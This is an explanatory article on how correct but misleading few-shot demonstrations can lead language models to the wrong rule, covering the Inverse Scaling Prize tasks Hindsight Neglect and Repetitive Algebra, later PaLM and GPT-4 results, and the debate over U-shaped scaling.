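# Correct but misleading few-shot examples, and whether larger language models are more easily misled by them

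## What does it mean for a correct example to mislead?

Correct but misleading few-shot examples are solved examples in a language model's input that contain no mistakes but still lead the model to the wrong rule. This can happen because a few examples nearly always fit more than one rule. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In *Inverse Scaling*, they named correct but misleading examples as one of four likely causes of this pattern.

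### Learning a task from the prompt

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and it produces an answer by adding likely words one at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the network's units affect one another. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. Most models in everyday use are then trained further. An instruction-tuned model has been trained to follow instructions, and a reasoning model has been trained to write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers.

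A prompt is the text a user gives a model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, showed how much a model can do with a prompt alone. For example, if a prompt contains several English sentences with their French translations, followed by an English sentence without one, the model supplies the missing translation. Each solved pair is a demonstration, the unsolved item is the query, and the whole process is called in-context learning. This process doesn't change the model's weights, so the model retains nothing of the task once the prompt is gone. A few-shot prompt contains a few demonstrations (k-shot if there are exactly k), and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, which was as many as fit in the model's context window.

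"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and found that few-shot performance rose faster with size than zero-shot performance did. The paper suggests that larger models may be better at learning from a prompt. It also lists an advantage of zero-shot prompts, which is that they avoid spurious correlations, meaning patterns that hold in the examples by accident. Together, these points raise the worry that a model that learns more from its examples might also learn more from their accidental patterns.

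### What counts as a larger model

A model's size can be measured by its number of parameters (weights) or by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train it. The two measures can rank models differently. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and took 546 zettaFLOPs to train (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations), while DeepMind's Chinchilla has only 70 billion parameters but took 563 zettaFLOPs. Chinchilla took more compute because DeepMind trained it on far more text. McKenzie and colleagues call a model larger if it had more training compute, whether through more parameters or more data, but they warn that comparisons between different families of models can still mislead.

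The computation used to train language models now varies widely. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3, more than a thousand times GPT-3's total. *Universal scaling law* (2026) gives Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 2.8 trillion parameters, sixteen times as many as GPT-3, though a model of that design uses only a fraction of its parameters on any given word.

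Newer models are not always larger, either. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from later training stages and from extra computation when the model is used. So if a 2026 model handles a misleading prompt better than GPT-3 did, size is only one of several differences that could explain it. The clearest evidence about size comes from comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way.

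### One prompt, two rules

Call the rule that the prompt's author has in mind h₁, the intended rule, and call some other rule h₂, the rival. Each takes an input x and returns an answer. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, set the problem out in two conditions:

- for every demonstration with input x and answer y, y = h₁(x) = h₂(x);
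- for the query, h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x).

Demonstrations that meet the first condition are underspecified, meaning they fit both rules equally well. Si and colleagues illustrate this with a set of reviews in which all the positive ones are of films and all the negative ones are of restaurants. The reviews are labeled only 1 or 0, with no indication of what the labels mean. A small version with invented reviews might look like this:

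| Review | Label in the prompt | h₁: is it positive? | h₂: is it about a film? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gripping film with a superb cast | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I left the cinema smiling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The soup was cold and the waiter rude | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overpriced pasta, never again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query: the best dumplings in town | ? | 1 | 0 |

Someone who wanted to sort reviews by sentiment expects a 1 for the dumplings. A model that has latched on to the topic answers 0, and it can point to four demonstrations out of four in its favour. Nothing in the prompt settles the matter. An author who wanted to sort by topic could have written exactly the same prompt, and then the model that went by sentiment would be the misled one. "Misled" is therefore always relative to what the author meant. (Models do lean towards some rules over others, and Si and colleagues measured those leanings.)

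### Why more examples may not help

A more careful author could rule out the topic rule by using a mixed set of reviews, but other rival rules would still fit the demonstrations. Suppose a task has two possible labels and N possible inputs, and the prompt shows k different inputs with their labels. If a rule is any assignment of labels to inputs, then 2^(N−k) rules fit all the demonstrations, and exactly half of them give the wrong answer on any query that the prompt has not already shown. Adding demonstrations reduces the number of rules that fit, but not the fraction that are wrong on a new query.

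Nobody would intend most of these rules, such as labeling by sentiment except in one particular review. In-context learning works because models favor some of the rules that fit the examples over others. Si and colleagues write that with so few demonstrations, a model can succeed only if its inductive biases happen to match the task or something else in the prompt steers it toward the intended rule.

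Demonstrations can fully determine a rule if everyone agrees beforehand on a narrow class of candidate rules, but even then the author has to choose the demonstrations carefully. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a test of rule learning in text games, gives an example in which a score is the sum of one number for each of two attributes. The demonstrations give 4 for ranger with prophet and 1 for merchant with berserker. The score for ranger with berserker could still be anything, since the 4 might come entirely from the ranger or entirely from the prophet. If a third demonstration gives 2 for merchant with prophet, the answer has to be 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, because the merchant and the prophet cancel out. The third demonstration helps because it shares an attribute value with each of the first two, and a pair unconnected to them would have left the score undetermined.

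The same holds for facts. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, give the prompt Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?, where the rule could be "capital" or "largest city". Adding Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul would show that the rule is "largest city". They also tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model on naming the sport that belonged to a country. With eight demonstrations from a pool that fitted several rules, the 235-billion-parameter model got 20.2% right; with eight from a pool that pointed to one rule, it got 60.2%. Increasing the number of ambiguous demonstrations from two to eight did not improve its accuracy (26.5% to 20.2%, a drop within the noise), while the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose slightly, from 12.2% to 16.4%. The gap between the pools is large at both sizes, but each pool held only ten pairs, and two models are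 too few to establish a trend with size.

### Why a good test score does not reveal the problem

A careful author would test the prompt on more items with known answers before relying on it. If those items come from the same source as the demonstrations, the test can't show which rule the model follows. On another thousand positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, a model scores 100% whether it follows sentiment or topic. To find out, the author needs items on which h₁ and h₂ give different answers, and collecting those requires already suspecting what h₂ is.

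*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, working on puzzles with coloured grids. The model's rule was to delete the most frequent colour. This correctly removed the grey template in every demonstration, but only because grey happened to be the most frequent colour each time. Such a rule can still produce the right answer on the test grid by coincidence, and anyone who looked only at the score would think the model had found the intended rule.

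Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, found a wide gap between how often models label new items correctly and how often they can state the rule behind the labels. They generated 100 or 200 demonstrations from a hidden rule about a few attributes and checked that every permitted rule that fitted them behaved the same way as the hidden one. Four instruction-tuned models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, then labelled 67% to 83% of new items correctly. When asked to state the rule, they gave one equivalent to the true rule in at most 6% of cases, and usually in none; they tended to list almost every attribute as relevant. A model may not use the rule it states, so this does not prove that the predictions rested on a wrong rule, but it suggests that accuracy is weak evidence that a model is using the right one.

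### Four failures that look similar

Wrong labels are the easiest problem to distinguish from correct but misleading examples. If someone labels a glowing film review 0, then y ≠ h₁(x) for that demonstration, and a proofreader who knows the intended rule can find the error. The same proofreader would find nothing to correct in the film-and-restaurant prompt, because every line is right. The fault lies in which reviews the author put together.

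Irrelevant text is different from a misleading example. In one control experiment in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the reviews in a sentiment prompt with plain facts such as "The sun rises in the east." A sentence like this may distract a model, but it does not suggest another way to sort reviews.

Sometimes the competing answer comes from the model's training, not the demonstrations. McKenzie and colleagues describe a task called Memo Trap, in which the model must write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". Models tend to write the memorised ending, "fonder", even though the instruction is clear and the prompt contains no demonstrations. Larger models did worse on this task too in most of the families tested, so lower scores in larger models do not by themselves show that demonstrations misled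 them.

The hardest failure to distinguish occurs when correct demonstrations hurt accuracy although no rival rule fits them. Qiu and colleagues replaced ordinary reviews with correctly labelled negated ones, like "I can't say this film is wonderful", labelled negative. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the zero-shot score, even though sentiment accounted for every label and an instruction named the task. By the counting argument, some rival rule h₂ always exists, so "no rival rule" can only mean none that a person could state in a line. Qiu and colleagues also suspect that a series of negated examples makes the reversal of meaning part of what the model infers, which comes close to a rival rule.

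### Falling curves and the meaning of chance

To see how performance on a task changes with model size, researchers plot accuracy against training compute, usually on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. On most tasks, accuracy rises with size. In inverse scaling, larger models do worse. In U-shaped scaling, accuracy falls at first, then rises again among still larger models. McKenzie and colleagues also found a case of the opposite pattern, in which performance improved and then got worse.

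The level of accuracy matters as much as whether it rises or falls. On a task with two possible answers, random guessing averages 50%, and over 300 questions the score will typically differ from that by about three percentage points. A model that scores 50% may simply be guessing. A score of 20% is too low to come from guessing, so the model's answers must depend on something related to the right answer, but in the wrong direction. With two labels and queries on which h₁ and h₂ always differ, every answer that is wrong under one rule is right under the other, so 20% accuracy by sentiment is 80% accuracy by topic. A score well below chance therefore suggests that the model is consistently following a wrong rule.

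Scores below chance, however, are good evidence that a model is following a mistaken rule only when the right answers are evenly split. In another of the contest's tasks, on a form of logical inference, the right answer was always "Yes". McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model with a general bias towards "No" would score close to zero on it without following any rule about logic.

Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation for U-shaped scaling, which they call speculative and did not test. In their account, small models can do neither the real task nor an easier "distractor" task that resembles it, so they score near chance. Medium-sized models can do the distractor task, so their scores fall. The largest models manage to ignore it, and scores rise again. McKenzie and colleagues explain misleading demonstrations in much the same way. Small models miss the accidental pattern and guess,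 they suggest, while larger ones find it and become consistently wrong. If that is right, scores fall below chance because models are becoming more capable, and a still larger model might recover. But if scores are still falling at the largest model tested, the results can't show whether the trend is plain inverse scaling or the left half of a U. An upturn also doesn't mean that the problem has gone away, since on several of the tasks that Wei and colleagues classed as U-shaped, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest.

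## What did the first experiments on model size find?

The Inverse Scaling Prize ran over two rounds in 2022, with $250,000 on offer. Each entrant submitted a dataset of at least 300 test items, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of how GPT-3 models of several sizes performed on it. The organisers, McKenzie and colleagues, received 50 submissions in the first round and 49 in the second, and awarded eleven of them third prizes of $5,000 each. They didn't award the $100,000 grand prize or any of the five $20,000 second prizes because they judged that no task met the criteria. Often the entrant hadn't made a strong enough case that the failure would matter in the real world.

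Entrants could test their items on GPT-3 while writing them, so a task might have exploited a quirk of GPT-3. To guard against this, the organisers also tested the tasks on DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and on research models from the AI company Anthropic, none of which entrants could access. They also hired contractors to answer a random sample of at least 50 items from each task, to check the answer key. A faulty key could have produced inverse scaling, because a more capable model would disagree with it more often.

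Even with these precautions, the eleven tasks aren't a fair sample. The judges were looking for tasks on which larger models did worse, among both the public and the private models. The contest can therefore show that such tasks exist and that the decline isn't limited to one developer's models, but it can't show how common such tasks are.

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by four likely causes. They attribute four tasks to a strong prior, meaning that the model repeats memorised text instead of following the prompt, and one to the model imitating bad reasoning that is common in its training text. Another four contain a distractor task, which the model does instead of the real one. The last two, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, have correct but misleading demonstrations. The contest didn't test any of these explanations, and there is some reason to doubt the classification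 of both of the last two tasks.

### Hindsight Neglect

An anonymous entrant, "The Floating Droid", submitted Hindsight Neglect in the first round. Each of its 315 items contains ten solved questions about bets, followed by an eleventh for the model to answer. Each question gives a bet's possible gains and losses with their probabilities, states the result, and asks whether the person who took the bet made the right decision, Y or N.

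The intended rule is to go by expected value, which is the average result if someone could take the same bet many times. To compute it, multiply each amount by its probability and add the results. A bet with a positive expected value is worth taking. These are two of the demonstrations and a query from the dataset, with the sums worked out:

| Bet | Expected value | What happened | By expected value | By result |
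|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: 91% lose $900, 9% win $5 | 0.91 × (−900) + 0.09 × 5 = −$818.55 | Lost $900 | N | N |
| Demonstration: 30% lose $5, 70% win $250 | 0.30 × (−5) + 0.70 × 250 = +$173.50 | Won $250 | Y | Y |
| Query: 94% lose $50, 6% win $5 | 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −$46.70 | Won $5 | N | Y |

In all ten demonstrations, people who took good bets won and people who took bad bets lost. In the query, the bettor took a very bad bet but happened to win $5, so the right answer is N, but a model that has learned the rule "Y if the person won" will answer Y.

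The two rules disagree on every query, so a wrong answer always matches the result rule. Right answers are harder to interpret, because a model could get this query right without multiplying anything. For all three bets in the table, checking whether the likelier result is a gain, or whether the larger of the two sums is a gain, also gives the correct letter.

On this task, the model also couldn't write out any reasoning before answering. The organisers compared the probabilities it gave to "Y" and "N" as the next piece of text and took the more probable letter as its answer.

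McKenzie and colleagues found that models in every family started near 50% and fell below it at around 10²² training operations. That is about the size of the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which took 1.2 × 10²². The full GPT-3 took about 26 times as much. The decline was strong in the Anthropic and DeepMind models. There were signs of a recovery at the largest sizes in Meta's OPT models and in GPT-3 FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on model-written answers that people rated highly. (Google's largest PaLM model and GPT-4 later did well on the task.)

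The small models had only been answering at random, so the falling curve doesn't mean that larger models lost the ability to work out expected values. One commenter on *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the post on the forum LessWrong that announced the first-round winners, had expected the opposite trend because calculating an expected value is harder than noticing who won. Another replied that the models were going from random answers to detecting wins and losses, and had never calculated expected values.

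### The decline during training

One drawback of comparing small and large models is that each point on the curve is a different model. Researchers can also study scale by following one model as it trains. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals, and researchers can run the same test on each.

McKenzie and colleagues tested eight Anthropic models, from 1.6 million to 51.5 billion parameters, each at 15 checkpoints during training. The first checkpoint came after about 34 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the last after 400 billion. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell with training at every model size. Most tasks showed less consistent trends, and on one of them accuracy rose and fell several times within a single training run.

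Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, ran a similar study on Pythia, a family of openly released models that suits the purpose well. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all eight trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They tested eight checkpoints of each, which gave 64 accuracy scores, and fitted this regression:

accuracy = b₀ + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N × log D)

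N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens so far, with every variable rescaled to a common unit. For Hindsight Neglect, the coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ were all negative (t = −4.22, −4.69 and −2.88). The first two mean that accuracy fell as models got larger and as they trained for longer. The third means that the fall during training was steeper in larger models. More parameters and more text both lowered accuracy, which gives some support for treating training compute as a single measure of size on this task.

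The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because eight checkpoints of one model are not eight independent models. Michaelov and Bergen also note that individual models could have quirks that other models of the same size and training wouldn't share. Still, every Pythia model was trained on the same text, so differences in training data can't explain the trend. A bigger limitation is that the Pythia models were trained with too little compute to show where the decline ends. By a common approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training the largest one took 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or about 2.2 × 10²², operations. That is barely past the point where the contest's models dropped below chance, so Pythia can show only the start of the decline.

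A later version of a model, with more training and better overall scores, might handle a certain prompt worse than the version someone originally tested. Michaelov and Bergen advise people to retest a model regularly if they rely on it and its developer keeps updating it.

### Repetitive Algebra

Tom Tseng, of the research organisation FAR AI, submitted the other task with misleading demonstrations, Repetitive Algebra. Each of its 1,000 items contains an instruction to answer some simple algebra questions, followed by ten solved equations and one unsolved equation. In the item McKenzie and colleagues print, the first nine equations all have the answer 39. The tenth is 5 = c + −30, with the answer 35. The unsolved equation is −11 = c + −50, and the model must choose between 39, which is correct, and 35.

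A model has several ways to arrive at an answer, and only one of them involves algebra:

| What the model does | Its answer | Score over many items |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the equation | 39 | 100% |
| Copies the commonest answer | 39 | 100% |
| Copies the latest answer | 35 | 0% |
| Guesses | 39 or 35 | about 50% |

Suppose a small model always copies the most common answer and a larger one always copies the most recent one. Accuracy would fall from 100% to 0% from the small model to the larger one, although neither can solve an equation. McKenzie and colleagues say this switch would produce inverse scaling.

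Accuracy can even fall while ability improves. Suppose a model solves a fraction s of the equations and copies an answer for the rest, choosing the most common answer a fraction q of the time and the latest answer otherwise. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)q. With invented numbers, a small model that solves nothing (s = 0) and mostly copies the most common answer (q = 0.8) scores 80%. A larger model that solves 30% of the equations (s = 0.3) but mostly copies the latest answer (q = 0.2) scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%. The larger model is better at algebra but scores 36 points lower. Accuracy alone isn't enough to work out s and q. Finding them would require testing the same equations without the repeated answers, or varying which answer came last.

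This task also may not belong with Hindsight Neglect, where the rival rule fits every demonstration. Here the rules "always answer 39" and "repeat the previous answer" both fail on the tenth demonstration. A model that copies the latest answer is therefore ignoring evidence in the prompt, which is a different mistake from choosing between two rules that fit equally well. McKenzie and colleagues describe the failure as recency bias, meaning too much weight on whatever came last. They connect it with an experiment by Misra and colleagues in which intervening distracting text made larger models worse at working out an entity's properties.

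The printed item contains a rival rule that fits all ten demonstrations, though this may be an accident. The first nine equations use the letter a, while the tenth equation and the query both use c. A model that learned "39 for a, 35 for c" would match every demonstration and then get the query wrong. A model could also get the query right by copying 39 from the ninth demonstration, −11 = a + −50, which is the query with a different letter. Because a model could reach each answer in several ways, a given score is hard to interpret.

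The results were mixed. As model size increased, accuracy fell in the Anthropic models, GPT-3 and Gopher, but rose steadily in PaLM. In OPT and GPT-3 FeedME, it mostly either rose throughout or fell and then rose. Michaelov and Bergen found that neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training text had a significant effect in Pythia, although accuracy appeared to fall during training in the 12-billion-parameter model. In the larger Anthropic models, accuracy rose and then fell during training.

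Two of these comparisons suggest that model size doesn't determine the trend. GPT-3 and OPT both go up to 175 billion parameters, and their training compute is within a factor of two (3.1 × 10²³ and 1.9 × 10²³), but their trends differ. GPT-3 FeedME is GPT-3 with some further training, and its trend differs from GPT-3's too. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the training data matters, since some collections of text may reward recency bias or arithmetic skill more than others. Because the trends differ between such similar models, Repetitive Algebra is weak evidence that larger models in general are more easily misled, and the contest's evidence for that claim comes mostly from Hindsight Neglect.

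### Is it wrong to judge a bet by its result?

The question in Hindsight Neglect is whether someone made "the right decision", which in ordinary speech can mean a decision that turned out well. The prompt never mentions expected value. A commenter on *Inverse Scaling Prize* made this objection soon after the announcement, arguing that every demonstration fits "winning is good, losing is bad" as well as it fits expected value, and that most people would find the first rule more natural. Another called the ambiguity genuine and doubted that any behaviour here would count as "good" for a model trained to continue text.

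The organisers replied that, in their check on human answers, the contractors had agreed with the answer key on 100% of the sampled items. But the organisers conceded that many people would probably do the task "wrong" and that clearer instructions might improve it. They also argued that a model that answers like the average internet user can still show inverse scaling, because people want models to be smarter than the average internet user.

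In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described decisions and their outcomes to participants and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision. In one experiment, which used money gambles, they told participants that a fair roulette wheel settled the results and that the person deciding had no information the participants lacked. In one case, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. The gamble is the better choice on average, with an expected value of $240. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision 7.5 on average when the man won and −6.5 when he lost.

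The choice and the odds were the same in both versions, so the result alone moved the average rating from favourable to unfavourable. Like many of the queries in Hindsight Neglect, the second version combines a good bet with an unlucky result, and the average participant's rating matched the answer that the dataset marks as wrong. Across all pairs of gambles that differed only in how much the person won, participants rated the luckier version higher 60% of the time and lower 12% of the time.

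Baron and Hershey considered whether participants were using "bad decision" to mean a decision with a bad outcome. They thought this unlikely, partly because people who said that outcomes shouldn't count were still influenced by them. In their first experiment, they asked eight participants whether outcomes should count, and seven said no.

A much larger study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), points to different beliefs. It repeated part of that first experiment with 692 participants, who judged a decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision 1.78 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.68 if it failed. Only 44 of the 705 people who completed the survey said that the outcome probably or definitely shouldn't count. In a medical case, unlike a bet with stated payoffs,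 people may take a death as a sign that the doctor missed something. But if so few people think outcomes shouldn't count, the contractors' perfect agreement with the answer key seems surprising.

The two findings may still be compatible. The printed query is far more lopsided than the gamble in Baron and Hershey's experiment. Few people would defend taking a 94% chance of losing $50 for a chance to win $5, even if someone took the bet once and won. Contractors who know they are checking a dataset probably also read such a question as a probability exercise with one correct answer. So the 100% figure shows that careful people can find the intended rule, but not that the wording is unambiguous or that people answering casually would agree.

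### Did the models learn the wrong rule from the prompt?

Outcome bias raises a more serious problem for the experiment. If people tend to judge decisions by their results, a lot of the text that models train on reflects that tendency, and a larger model predicts that text better. It might therefore call a lucky bet "the right decision" without having learned anything from the ten demonstrations. One commenter on the announcement similarly guessed that training text resembling these prompts is more often about what happened than about probabilities.

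If that is correct, Hindsight Neglect belongs with the tasks in which models imitate flaws in human writing, and it provides little evidence about misleading examples. The scores reported so far fit either explanation, because accuracy would fall with size whether larger models were better at spotting the pattern in the demonstrations or better at reproducing a human habit. The decline during training also fits both, because both skills should improve as a model sees more text.

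Two further experiments could distinguish between the explanations. The first would remove the demonstrations and ask only the final question. If larger models still judge the bet by its result, they had that habit before seeing the prompt. If they return to chance or do better, the demonstrations were responsible. The second would keep ten demonstrations, but in half of them someone would lose a good bet or win a bad one. The result would then no longer predict the answer, so a model that had been relying on the pattern in the prompt should stop judging bets by their results.

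No published study appears to have run either one. McKenzie and colleagues label their main results "zero-shot", but for Hindsight Neglect this means only that they added nothing to the entrant's prompt, which already contained the ten demonstrations. They also ran versions with extra examples before the prompt. These raised the Anthropic models' accuracy on the task at every size, but the larger models still did worse than the smaller ones.

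Wei and colleagues came closest to a balanced test when they ran the task on PaLM. In one version, they put a complete extra item before the usual prompt, including its ten demonstrations, final question and correct answer. The final question in each item breaks the pattern, so the model saw 21 solved bets, and the correct answer went against the bet's result in only one of them. A commenter on the announcement had asked for this kind of test, wondering whether one counterexample would solve the problem or whether the other examples would overwhelm it.

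The misleading examples seem to have outweighed the extra item for the 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 20.0% to 21.3%, or four more correct answers out of 315. When Wei and colleagues used the same extra item for every query instead of a random one each time, its accuracy was 14.0%. The 62-billion-parameter model improved from 44.8% to 62.5% with the random items and to 61.3% with the fixed one.

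A single counterexample refutes the rule "Y if the person won", so these prompts no longer fit both rules. The smaller model still answered mostly by the result. The other twenty examples may have outweighed the counterexample, or the model may already have had the habit from training, and one counterexample in 21 is too weak a test to tell which. The larger model's improvement shows that the contents of a prompt can change how a model answers. But a prompt can correct a habit whether it came from training or from earlier examples, so the improvement doesn't show where the habit came from either.

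A task that doesn't draw on a human bias would avoid the difficulty. Another commenter on *Inverse Scaling Prize* described one, in which the model has to say which of two objects is heavier. In the demonstrations, the pairs are an elephant or an ant, a house or a table, and a potato or a pea, always with the heavier object first. The query pairs a feather with a tiger, in that order. People don't generally assume that the first object named is heavier, so a model that answers "feather" most likely picked up the rule from the demonstrations. The commenter reported that language models often pick up this kind of cue, but didn't know whether larger ones do so more.

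## Did the failure disappear in later models?

Wei and colleagues used Google's PaLM to see whether accuracy kept falling. Its largest version took more than four times as much computation to train as Gopher or Chinchilla, the largest models in the contest. They tested four sizes of PaLM. The three larger ones were trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so size is the main difference between them, but the smallest was trained on only 40 billion.

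| PaLM parameters | Training operations | Hindsight Neglect | Repetitive Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 46.7% | 22.0% |
| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 20.0% | 39.9% |
| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 44.8% | 44.6% |
| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 88.3% | 90.6% |

Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, the task about bets, falls and then rises as models get larger. The smallest model scored close to chance. The 8-billion-parameter model judged the bet by its result on 252 of the 315 queries, while the largest model did so on 37.

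The recovery depends heavily on that one largest model. The 62-billion-parameter model did much better than the 8-billion one but still scored slightly below chance. Oddly, PaLM had begun to recover at 2.9 × 10²³ training operations, whereas McKenzie and colleagues found a strong decline in the DeepMind models, which went up to nearly twice that. The turning point apparently depends on something besides training compute.

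On Repetitive Algebra, accuracy rose with each increase in model size. The smallest model scored far below chance, which means it usually picked the latest answer in the prompt. The smallest model in this family was therefore the most easily misled.

In the version of their paper published in 2023, Wei and colleagues classed six of the contest's eleven tasks as U-shaped and four as still getting worse with size. Only Repetitive Algebra improved throughout.

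### The dispute over the first version

The first version of the paper, from November 2022, covered only the four tasks that had won prizes in the first round. Wei and colleagues changed the prompts so that the model wrote its answer freely instead of choosing between two options by probability, and they included at least one solved example in every prompt. For Hindsight Neglect, they used three solved examples instead of ten. They reported U-shaped curves on three of the four tasks, with Hindsight Neglect scores of 50%, 22%, 33% and 100% from the smallest model to the largest.

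Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organisers, objected that these were no longer the tasks on which the contest had found inverse scaling. Adding a solved item is probably a big hint on a task that originally had no solved items. And if a pattern in the demonstrations causes the failure, removing most of the demonstrations weakens that pattern. He didn't think the results were strong evidence that the trends reverse.

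Wei and colleagues reran the experiments with the contest's prompts and scoring. Perez was then satisfied with the setup and said the U-shaped results were at least somewhat surprising, given how consistently performance had declined in other model families.

His objection made some difference to the numbers. With the original prompts, the largest model scored 88.3% on Hindsight Neglect instead of 100%. The 8-billion-parameter model barely changed, from 22% to 20.0%, so the U didn't depend on the altered prompts. (The scoring method changed too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using fewer demonstrations.)

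In the second version, Jason Wei accidentally swapped the 62-billion-parameter model's scores on Hindsight Neglect and on a task about negated questions, and the paper reported two U-shaped tasks instead of three. He found the mistake when he reran both tasks for the third version. It matters little for Hindsight Neglect, because swapping the final scores back still gives a U (46.7%, 20.0%, 29.0% and 88.3%).

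### Why might accuracy recover?

Wei and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that medium-sized models do an easier "distractor" task instead of the real one, and that only large models can ignore it. In their account, the distractor in Hindsight Neglect is noticing how the bet turned out, while the real task is working out its expected value. In Repetitive Algebra, the distractor is copying the latest answer, and the real task is arithmetic.

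An early version of the paper called this idea "hand-wavy". Wei and colleagues considered measuring how well each model does the distractor task alone, but noted that this test would be imperfect because the two tasks might affect each other in the same prompt.

The PaLM scores on Hindsight Neglect fit the explanation well. The Repetitive Algebra scores fit only if the low point of the U lies at or below 1 billion parameters, where nobody tested PaLM. The same assumption could make the explanation fit any curve that starts below chance and rises, so the algebra scores provide little support for the explanation.

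The ten demonstrations in Hindsight Neglect fit both rules equally well, so they give a model no reason to use expected values, even if it can calculate them. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a model eventually becomes capable enough to infer the real task from the instructions without relying too heavily on the examples. But the only instruction in Hindsight Neglect is to say whether someone "made the right decision".

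One possible clue is that every question states the odds and the payoffs, which aren't needed to see who won. A larger model might be better at noticing this, or it might have learned from its training text that questions like this are usually probability exercises. In either case, the model's preference between two rules that fit the examples changed with size. Repetitive Algebra is a simpler case, because the prompt asks for the solution to an equation, and a model that gets better at arithmetic has less need to copy from the examples.

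### Showing the model how to reason

Wei and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting. This time they wrote step-by-step reasoning by hand for the extra solved item before the usual prompt. As a control, they used the same item with only its answer.

| PaLM parameters | Hindsight Neglect, answer only | Hindsight Neglect, with reasoning | Repetitive Algebra, answer only | Repetitive Algebra, with reasoning |
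|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 54.9% | 7.4% | 1.8% |
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 56.5% | 16.9% | 46.0% |
| 62 billion | 61.3% | 90.8% | 36.8% | 51.2% |
| 540 billion | 86.7% | 97.1% | 79.3% | 64.5% |

With reasoning, the U-shaped curve in Hindsight Neglect disappears and accuracy rises with model size. The 8-billion-parameter model gained the most, but its accuracy of 56.5% was only a little better than guessing. It had mostly stopped judging by the result, but it still didn't reliably work out the right answer. The 62-billion-parameter model went from 61.3% to 90.8%, so it could do the task once it had seen how.

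With the same models and queries, performance can either fall and then rise as model size increases, or rise steadily, depending on the prompt. For this reason, Wei and colleagues suggested that whether inverse scaling occurs depends on the prompt as well as the task.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the reasoning itself. A worked solution gives a model room to calculate, but it also shows which calculation to do, which removes the ambiguity that made the demonstrations misleading. McKenzie and colleagues make the related point that the method requires someone to write the example reasoning by hand. Someone who can write it already knows the intended rule and can state it.

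Chain of thought doesn't fix every misleading prompt. On Repetitive Algebra, it helped the two middle models but lowered the largest one's accuracy from 79.3% to 64.5%. That model had scored 90.6% without any extra item. With chain of thought, a model can end on a number that isn't one of the two options, so a score below 50% no longer necessarily means that it copied the latest answer.

### GPT-4

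OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the other early sign of a recovery. It plots accuracy on Hindsight Neglect for three sizes of GPT-3, then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accuracy falls across the first four models, then rises to 100% for GPT-4. OpenAI used the result as an example of a capability that is hard to predict. It had accurately forecast GPT-4's overall prediction error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but anyone who extended the Hindsight Neglect curve would have expected GPT-4 to fail.

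The jump is weaker evidence about the effect of size than the PaLM results are. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or training data. McKenzie and colleagues weren't sure whether GPT-4 belonged to the same series as the earlier models, or whether the version in the plot had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), further training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about seventy times as much compute to train as GPT-3, so it was probably a much larger model, but much else may also have changed.

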